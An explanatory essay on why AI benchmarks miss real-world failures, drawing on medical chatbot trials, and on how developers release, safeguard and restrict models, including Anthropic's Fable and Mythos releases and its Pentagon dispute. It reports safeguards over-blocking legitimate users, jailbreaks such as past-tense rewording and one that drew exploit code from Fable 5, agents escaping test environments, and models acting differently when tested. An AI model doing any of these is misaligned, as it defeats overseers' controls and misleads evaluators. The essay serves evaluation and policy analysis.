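In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers want to measure. A multiple-choice exam in pharmacology is meant to measure knowledge of drugs, but it also rewards skill at ruling out wrong options, which is no help when a nurse asks a question without listing possible answers. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. A sound test of dosing for adults may be a poor guide to dosing for newborns. Baxter could address both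 kinds of validity because it knew what its pump was for and who would use it.

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the evaluation gap between tests before release and real use. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't accurately measure the ability their makers say they measure, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Second, benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, nobody can think of every way a model might fail, so no set of tests covers them all.

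The studies that Bengio and colleagues cite support this to different degrees. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. But the researchers found these errors in an experiment, so a developer could also have found them before release with better-chosen tests. Bhimani and others (2025) found that models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous medical responses across more than 300,000 interactions. Bengio and colleagues describe these interactions as real but give no rate for such responses, and even an excellent system would probably give some bad answers in that many conversations. In the simplest example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024)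 got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which AI systems scored well on tests but gave disappointing results in use. In one case, models that did well on programming tests still put security flaws into nearly 40% of their programs. The tests checked whether the programs worked, but good software must also be secure. The cases can show that this happens in several fields, but not how often.

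### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom that directly measured the gap between test results and performance in use for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home who must decide whether to get medical help. In one, a 20-year-old student has a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each scenario, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

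The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most searched the web or relied on what they knew. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each participant responded to up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

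The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

People who could consult a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who had a search engine, even though the model itself named one 19 times out of 20. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses to that question were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

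The correct conditions disappeared in two places:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between participant and model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points because the condition never came up in the conversation, and by at least another 31 because participants left it out of their answers.

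Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

The models made mistakes too. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

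Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants had trouble recognising it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

### Exam questions and simulated patients

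Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but these scores had little relation to participants' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

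The conversations suggest an explanation. Whoever writes an exam question has already selected the relevant symptoms and put them into medical language. In the trial, participants had to do this themselves, and more than half of the first messages that the researchers read were incomplete. The exam measured medical knowledge well enough, but the models did not lack that knowledge.

The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which a language model, told to act as the patient, replaced the participants. This test did include a conversation, and developers like it because it is quick. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They were also much more uniform, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

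A test that is too easy can still be useful if the scenarios that are hard in the test are also hard in reality. To check this, the researchers fitted a line to predict the participants' score in each scenario from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that ten extra points for the simulated patients went with ten extra points for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. A developer therefore could not have used the simulation to find out which scenarios to worry about. One likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and describes it fluently, so it rarely forgets a symptom or misses the one suggestion that fits.

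The trial has limits. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone with a real headache might try harder or panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search works quite well. Most importantly, the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people will benefit. A model that asked better questions could prevent much of the first loss, but the second would remain as long as people have to choose from a list of suggestions they cannot judge.

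### What newer models add

Within weeks of ChatGPT Health's launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to reply with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). In emergencies, it chose an option less urgent than D in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%).

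Those 64 responses came from only four cases, each describing either an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health chose correctly in all 128 responses. The 33 errors are therefore good evidence of a problem with asthma attacks like the one described, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

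Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also questioned the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not use ChatGPT Health, so they tested the leading general models of early 2026. In their own version of the asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to reply with a single letter, and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Two Claude models got it right every time in both formats.

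They then ran the 60 original cases through six models. A doctor checked that the rewritten, patient-style messages kept the medical facts.

| Question and form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low, four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

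This time free answers scored worse. But all the free answers scored as not urgent enough in the emergencies had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day option. C means within 24 to 48 hours and D means the emergency department now, so the language models doing the scoring put these answers under C. Whether "see a doctor today" is dangerous advice for that asthma attack is a medical question that can't be answered from the scale. A doctor reviewed 23 of the free answers, including many that were hard to score, and rated 20 as safe.

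Neither study involved patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect chatbots to perform worse with real users than in their test, because people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask about what is missing, which the test did not allow. Conversations from the trial by Bean and colleagues show both effects: 16 of 30 people began with too little information, and seven of those 16 supplied more later. How far a current model can make up for missing information depends on how well it asks for it, which a test with a single message cannot measure.

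Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which do not make the person any safer, the banner appeared in none of them. A tester who had tried only the versions without blood test results would have found no failures.

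*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a more favourable result from a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings to report and can tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one, both of which the public in the British trial found hard. The two trials differed in other ways too, but together they suggest that a result for one group of users may not hold for another.

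Researchers at Penn State found that chatbots answered nearly 76% of ordinary people's health questions accurately. This again measures only the answers, and there is little evidence about what people did with them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that studies of self-triage relied largely on what people said they intended to do. Even *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, which covers 116,890 real sessions with a public symptom checker in 2025, records what users said they planned to do, not whether they went to a doctor.

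### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the hospital asks its dosing assistant 3,000 questions and finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest p that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without an error, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million uses. The true number may well be lower, even zero, but the hospital can't conclude this from the test. The hospital would need three million error-free tests to lower the bound to one error in a million. ChatGPT answers health questions from more than 40 million people a day, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean more than 40,000 wrong answers daily.

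The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If they were, the 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies would give a bound of 2.3%. But the tests cover only four illnesses, and a model that recognises a stroke in one version will probably recognise it in the next. If each illness counts as a single test, the exact formula gives a bound of 53%. The right bound is presumably somewhere in between, but calculating it requires knowing how strongly the model's results are correlated across versions of the same illness.

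The test questions must also have the same mix as the questions in real use. Suppose all 3,000 dosing questions gave the concentration in milligrams per millilitre, but 5% of the nurses' questions give it as a ratio, such as 1 in 1,000, and the model gets a tenth of those wrong. The error rate in use is then 5% × 10% = 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million, which is five times the calculated upper bound. More tests of the same kind would lower that bound, but the error rate in use would still be 0.5%.

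A hospital can avoid this mistake by sampling the questions its own nurses ask. A developer testing a general-purpose model before release has no equivalent set of questions to sample. The formula still works, but its bound applies only to the questions the developer chose.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Developers can get more information from each test by recording how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by giving the model the same prompt many times or, with less computation, from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular answer. A prompt that the model refuses on the first try may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply.

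Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is fairly regular. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−ln p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten worst prompts in the test.

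For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will elicit a harmful reply about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. A developer could predict this after testing 1,000 prompts, even if none of them had produced a harmful reply.

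The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the worst prompt were this close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A developer could use forecasts this accurate as a warning of trouble, but not to show that a model meets a strict safety target.

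Using the method requires knowing a great deal about future use. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same automatic generator, and did not study what happens when the two differ. They point out that real attackers adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses as its abilities grow. Someone also has to define the harmful behaviour beforehand so that a program can detect it. This is possible for a recipe for chlorine gas but harder for an omission from a discharge summary, which is harmful only if it matters to that patient. The method therefore extends a test's results to more prompts of the same kind, but does not help with the concentrations written as ratios.

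### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a developer can make tests resemble real use by drawing them from real conversations. The developer takes recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each off before one of the model's replies. The new model then writes that reply. The developer looks for kinds of misbehaviour it has not seen before and estimates how common each kind will be. After release, it can check these estimates against the rates in real use.

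For a popular chatbot, replaying real conversations is clearly a better test than exam questions. The messages include the half-finished descriptions and narrow questions that people actually type, so testers don't have to invent them. A model may also be less likely to recognise a genuine conversation as a test. That would help with another problem Bengio and colleagues describe, which is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently.

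But replaying old conversations assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If the new model can read scans and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few scans. The user's later messages also respond to the old model, so if the new model asks a patient about a stiff neck, the patient can't reply. For medical advice, the developer also doesn't know what was wrong with the person, so it has no correct diagnosis to check the new model's reply against. It could identify a reply that every doctor would call dangerous, but the replay would end before the user decided what to do. In the British trial, at least half the loss with GPT-4o occurred at that step.

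Replaying conversations also requires access to them, which new developers and those whose models people download may not have. A hospital can replay its own nurses' questions whenever it changes models, and these would suit its purposes better than a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT.

### Trials with users

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a varied group of real users before release. They paid the 1,298 participants in their own trial £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff time and the doctors' work will have cost more, but a large company could easily afford such a trial for each of its model's most common uses.

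Choosing those uses is harder. A trial needs particular tasks and people, and a standard for judging the results. Ten scenarios about common illnesses provide no information about legal advice and little about rare diseases. Trials are also too small to find rare failures. If none of 600 responses had been dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous responses would still have been 0.5%. Trials also take time, and the results of the British one appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, 16 months after the last participant had finished. A deployer could act on its own results much sooner, if the developer did not change the model in the meantime.

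A trial also needs a comparison. Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of a system as the change it makes in what a person can do:

utility = ability after using the system − ability before, or without it.

The control group in the British trial showed how people perform without the chatbots. People using the chatbots chose the right action 43% of the time, and people using a search engine did no better. Without that comparison, the result would have seemed a failure of the chatbots. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want to know how people who have used a system later perform without it. Nurses might make fewer dosing errors with the assistant, but more errors than before when it stops working. To find out, the hospital would have to test them again without it after months of use.

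### Matching abilities to tasks

Since nobody can run a trial for every use, some researchers want to predict performance from a model's underlying abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate the idea with the high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of their attempts is little use without the heights of the bars, but if we know they can reliably clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three.

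To find a model's equivalent of two metres, they assembled about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, such as memory, planning and understanding other people, on a scale from 0 to 5. The team dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the rest into eight. For each ability that a question requires, they calculate a margin:

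margin = ln(ability) − demand.

A statistical model combines the margins into a probability that the AI system answers correctly, giving most weight to the weakest margin. The team then uses the model and each system's right and wrong answers to estimate its abilities, with a range of uncertainty for each.

For the other half of the comparison, the team asked 410 employees in six kinds of job to choose the five abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and to divide 100 points among them. An AI system's suitability for an activity is the geometric average of its ability scores, weighted by these points. A low score reduces a geometric average more than it would an ordinary one.

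This method needs less knowledge of future use than the other methods. A developer could publish a profile before anyone had chosen a use. Years later, a hospital could compare it with the demands of a new task without rerunning the benchmarks. Employees don't need to know anything about AI to describe their work, and their descriptions stay valid when a new model appears.

However, the resulting score is only comparative, because the employees said how important each ability was to a task but not how much of it the task needs. Suppose a task depends equally on two abilities. One system has a level of 20 in both, and another has 100 in one and 4 in the other. Both score √(20 × 20) = √(100 × 4) = 20, but if the task requires at least 10 in each, only the first system can do it. Prunty and colleagues also found that workplace activities drew on much the same core of abilities, which may make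 it hard to tell suitable tasks from unsuitable ones using the scores.

The profiles also share some weaknesses of the benchmarks they are based on. None of the questions reached the highest level of demand on any of the eight abilities, so the profiles provide little evidence about the hardest work. And an ability that a model shows on benchmark questions may not appear when a tired nurse asks something in shorthand. Prunty and colleagues therefore say that the scores can help decide which tasks are worth a pilot but do not replace one.

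## How do developers decide on release, and who limits the uses afterwards?

A developer can find out how people will use a model only by letting them use it. By then some may have come to harm, and others will have built their work around the model, which makes it hard to withdraw. David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what needs changing, and by the time they know, change has become expensive.

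Developers ease the dilemma by releasing a model in stages and keeping some control over it afterwards. How much control they keep depends mainly on whose computers run the model.

### Four forms of release

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. In other forms of release, the weights stay with the developer or a cloud company it trusts.

| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
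|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by its own staff | Every request, and often what came of the answer | Everything | All use, at little cost |
| Limited access for chosen organisations | Usually the requests, who sent them and the stated purpose | The model, the safeguards and the list of users | One organisation's access, or everyone's |
| Public service | Many of the requests, but rarely who is asking or why | The model and the safeguards | Single accounts, or the whole service at a high cost to its users |
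| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing | Only later versions | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Internal use reveals some of a model's abilities before release. Before Anthropic released its latest top model in November 2026, its engineers used the model for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the staff of an AI company are unusual users, because they know how models fail and don't work in conditions like those of a nurse setting a syringe pump at night.

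Internal use can also be dangerous. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments. It lists weak controls on models before release among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety.

Under limited access, the developer chooses which outsiders can use a model. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a small group of organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought at the time that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Some of these organisations reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix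 hidden* (2026). At the consultancy Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, work that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These figures come from Anthropic and its customers, but even a fraction of the reported benefit would be large for a release to so few users.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, provide code for exploiting one. The US government responded with export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5, worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's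 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

A developer can therefore recall a model it hosts, and faster than Baxter could collect its pumps from hospitals. But Anthropic's customers lost a tool they were paying for, and companies that defended critical infrastructure with Mythos 5 had to wait for the government to approve it again. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to models of this class, so it's unclear how much danger the suspension prevented.

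### What stands in for an intended use

Baxter's statement of intended use covers only one use, whereas a developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses and permits the rest, including uses whose hazards nobody has examined.

Some policies add conditions for uses where a mistake would be serious. Under the version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025, a company that uses Claude to give the public advice in fields such as health or law must have a qualified professional review the advice and must tell people that it is using AI. These conditions resemble the controls that a hazard analysis might produce. However, they cover only consumer products, so a dosing assistant for a hospital's own nurses would probably fall outside them. Anthropic also cannot tell whether the professional reads the advice before approving it.

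Such policies can shift responsibility as well as reduce risk. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. A deployer that skips a required review has broken the policy, even if only the developer knew how often the model makes mistakes.

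Developers enforce some of their rules automatically with classifiers, which are small AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A classifier can use only the text to judge a request. A request for a model to look for flaws in a hospital's booking system may read the same whether the sender maintains the system or plans to hold it to ransom.

Access by purpose is one way around this problem. The developer blocks such requests from the general public but allows them from people who have shown who they are and what work they do.

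### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Anthropic charges the same for both, so a customer cannot get Mythos by paying more.

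One hospital could use both. Its security team might apply for access to Mythos to look for flaws in the network that connects the pumps, while a nurse asks Fable for a pump rate.

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity has had three tiers since October, when *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced them. A summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), gives some of the conditions. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, need the second tier, which admits only organisations. In the higher tiers Anthropic blocks fewer requests but requires stricter identity checks and security. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data, presumably so it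 can investigate if something goes wrong.

These checks provide two of the things Baxter had from the start, a known user and a stated purpose. A verified security team still has to find out for itself how well Mythos works on the team's systems and how many flaws it misses.

For everyone else, Anthropic chose to block too much rather than too little. When the safeguards in Fable 5 stopped a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions in which this happened at under 5% on average. That may sound small, but attackers are probably much rarer. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attempted cyberattack, that the safeguards catch every attempt, and that they intervene in 5% of sessions. The share of interrupted sessions that belong to attackers is then

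1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.05) = 0.2%.

The other 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions belong to legitimate users. Some of these users will be security professionals, who can seek verification instead of rewording their requests until one gets through.

Anthropic has adjusted the safeguards repeatedly since June. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a stricter classifier, which the company admitted would also flag more harmless programming. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, but kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to harm them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes further changes after customers gave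 feedback on safeguards and data retention.

Baxter would have needed a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect its pump's safety or effectiveness. Anthropic could correct its mistakes within weeks, which is an advantage when nobody can predict the uses. But customers might find that work the model did in June is blocked in July and possible again in August.

Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be catastrophic. Both would presumably give the same answer about the pump rate, whether or not it was correct, and nobody would check who was asking or how they planned to use it.

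### How far developers enforce their policies

There is little independent evidence on enforcement. Developers ban accounts that break their rules and publish some of the cases, but the share of violations they catch cannot be calculated from the number of bans, because nobody knows how many violations they miss.

The figures for Fable have the same limitation. Anthropic reported that its July classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' jailbreak in over 99% of cases, which is a good result, but for one technique the company already knew about. It also reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is more reassuring because the testers came from outside the company. But Poireault's dates imply that outsiders had needed only days to get round the previous safeguards. Anthropic has since opened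 a programme for security researchers to report further jailbreaks.

Enforcement against commercial rivals seems to have been weaker. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract abilities by training a model on another model's answers, which American companies' terms generally forbid. If the committee is right, rivals broke these terms on a large scale while using services that the American companies ran.

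Ordinary professional uses are even harder to police, because a forbidden request may look just like a permitted one. A question about chest pain could come from a patient, a novelist or a medical student. When OpenAI discouraged medical use of its models, it could have blocked all such questions, but that would also have turned away everyone with a good reason to ask.

An auditor could measure enforcement directly by opening test accounts, breaking the policy in known ways and counting how many of the accounts the developer stops. This would work for phishing e-mails or questions about weapons, but not for a condition such as professional review, because deployers meet or ignore it outside the developer's systems.

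### Publishing the weights

Once a developer has published the weights, it loses most of these tools. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that nobody can revoke a download, limit how often someone runs a model on their own hardware, or restore safeguards to a model they do not control. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer will rarely learn that someone has broken it.

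Governments have trouble keeping track of these models too. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to trace. It compares them with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American telephone carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and removing it took years and billions of dollars. The comparison probably exaggerates the cost, since a company can usually replace a language model much more easily than a telephone network. But the company first has to know that it is using the model, which may be inside a product it bought from someone else.

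Open weights are also useful partly because no one controls them centrally. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records outside the building. It can adapt the model to its own documents and keep using the exact version it tested. No government or developer can suspend that copy for 19 days. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) similarly describes developers who want models they can download, modify and run themselves.

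Open weights also let more people look for faults. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says they give start-ups, teachers and governments access to tools they would otherwise lack, and let independent researchers study and stress-test the models directly. Researchers outside Anthropic can prompt Fable, but they can't examine its parameters or test the effect of changing them. Anthropic has made proposals for regulating open models, but it sells closed ones, so it has a commercial interest in how governments treat its competitors.

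The danger of open weights depends largely on how capable the models are. Mishcon de Reya considers the public evidence on today's models incomplete, and sees a much stronger case for concern as open models approach the best ones in dangerous abilities. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity. If that gap persists, an open model will match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.2 between about March and June 2027, and people will be able to use it without an identity check.

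On this view, limited access mainly gives defenders time. A few months could help them a great deal, given how many flaws the users of Mythos Preview reported between April and July. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that finding flaws protects services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the repairs. Hospitals are often slow at this because they cannot switch off their equipment whenever a repair arrives.

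Keeping the weights private does not make a model safe either. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* acknowledges that some of the most disturbing examples of AI risk involved agents running on closed models. It argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed, and supports openness where people can manage the risks responsibly. A developer could do this by running a model as a public service for several months before publishing the weights. Publishing them can't be reversed, and the delay would let the developer first observe real uses and fix some of the faults they exposed. However, the developer would lose some of its lead over competitors who publish at once.

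The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. Two other gaps it identifies make this one more serious. The British government has no statutory power to demand access to a model before release, and it lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. It could at least ask the developer of a hosted model to switch it off, but it can act on open weights only before they are published, when it may not have seen the model.

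Britain currently relies on voluntary cooperation. The AI Security Institute has tested over 30 models this way, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Narayan, a government minister, wants regulators to deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. That approach makes sense for a dosing assistant, whose risks depend on the ward where it is used. It is less convincing for a model that could help a stranger attack the hospital's network, because the attacker would not seek a regulator's approval.

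New powers would also have limited reach because, as the committee observes, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, open and closed, outside British jurisdiction. The committee therefore wants an international convention as well as new domestic law. Export controls are limited too, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work, though only if governments apply them at the right points. In June the American government could stop Fable 5 because one company was able to turn it off, which would have been impossible for a model already on thousands of hard drives.

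### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but they later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

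During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the military was reportedly already using Claude through Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

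It is not publicly known whether Claude helped select the school as a target. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The last could refer to Claude, another part of Maven, or the way officers treated the results. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

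Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). A developer normally sees more of how its model is used when it supplies one known customer under contract than when it serves the public. Here Anthropic knew the customer and the use was among the most serious, but it still could not say what its model had done.

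The limits Anthropic wanted might not have excluded this use anyway. If a person approved every target, the strikes were not fully autonomous. Much then depends on how carefully people checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams may have worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

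On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

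Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

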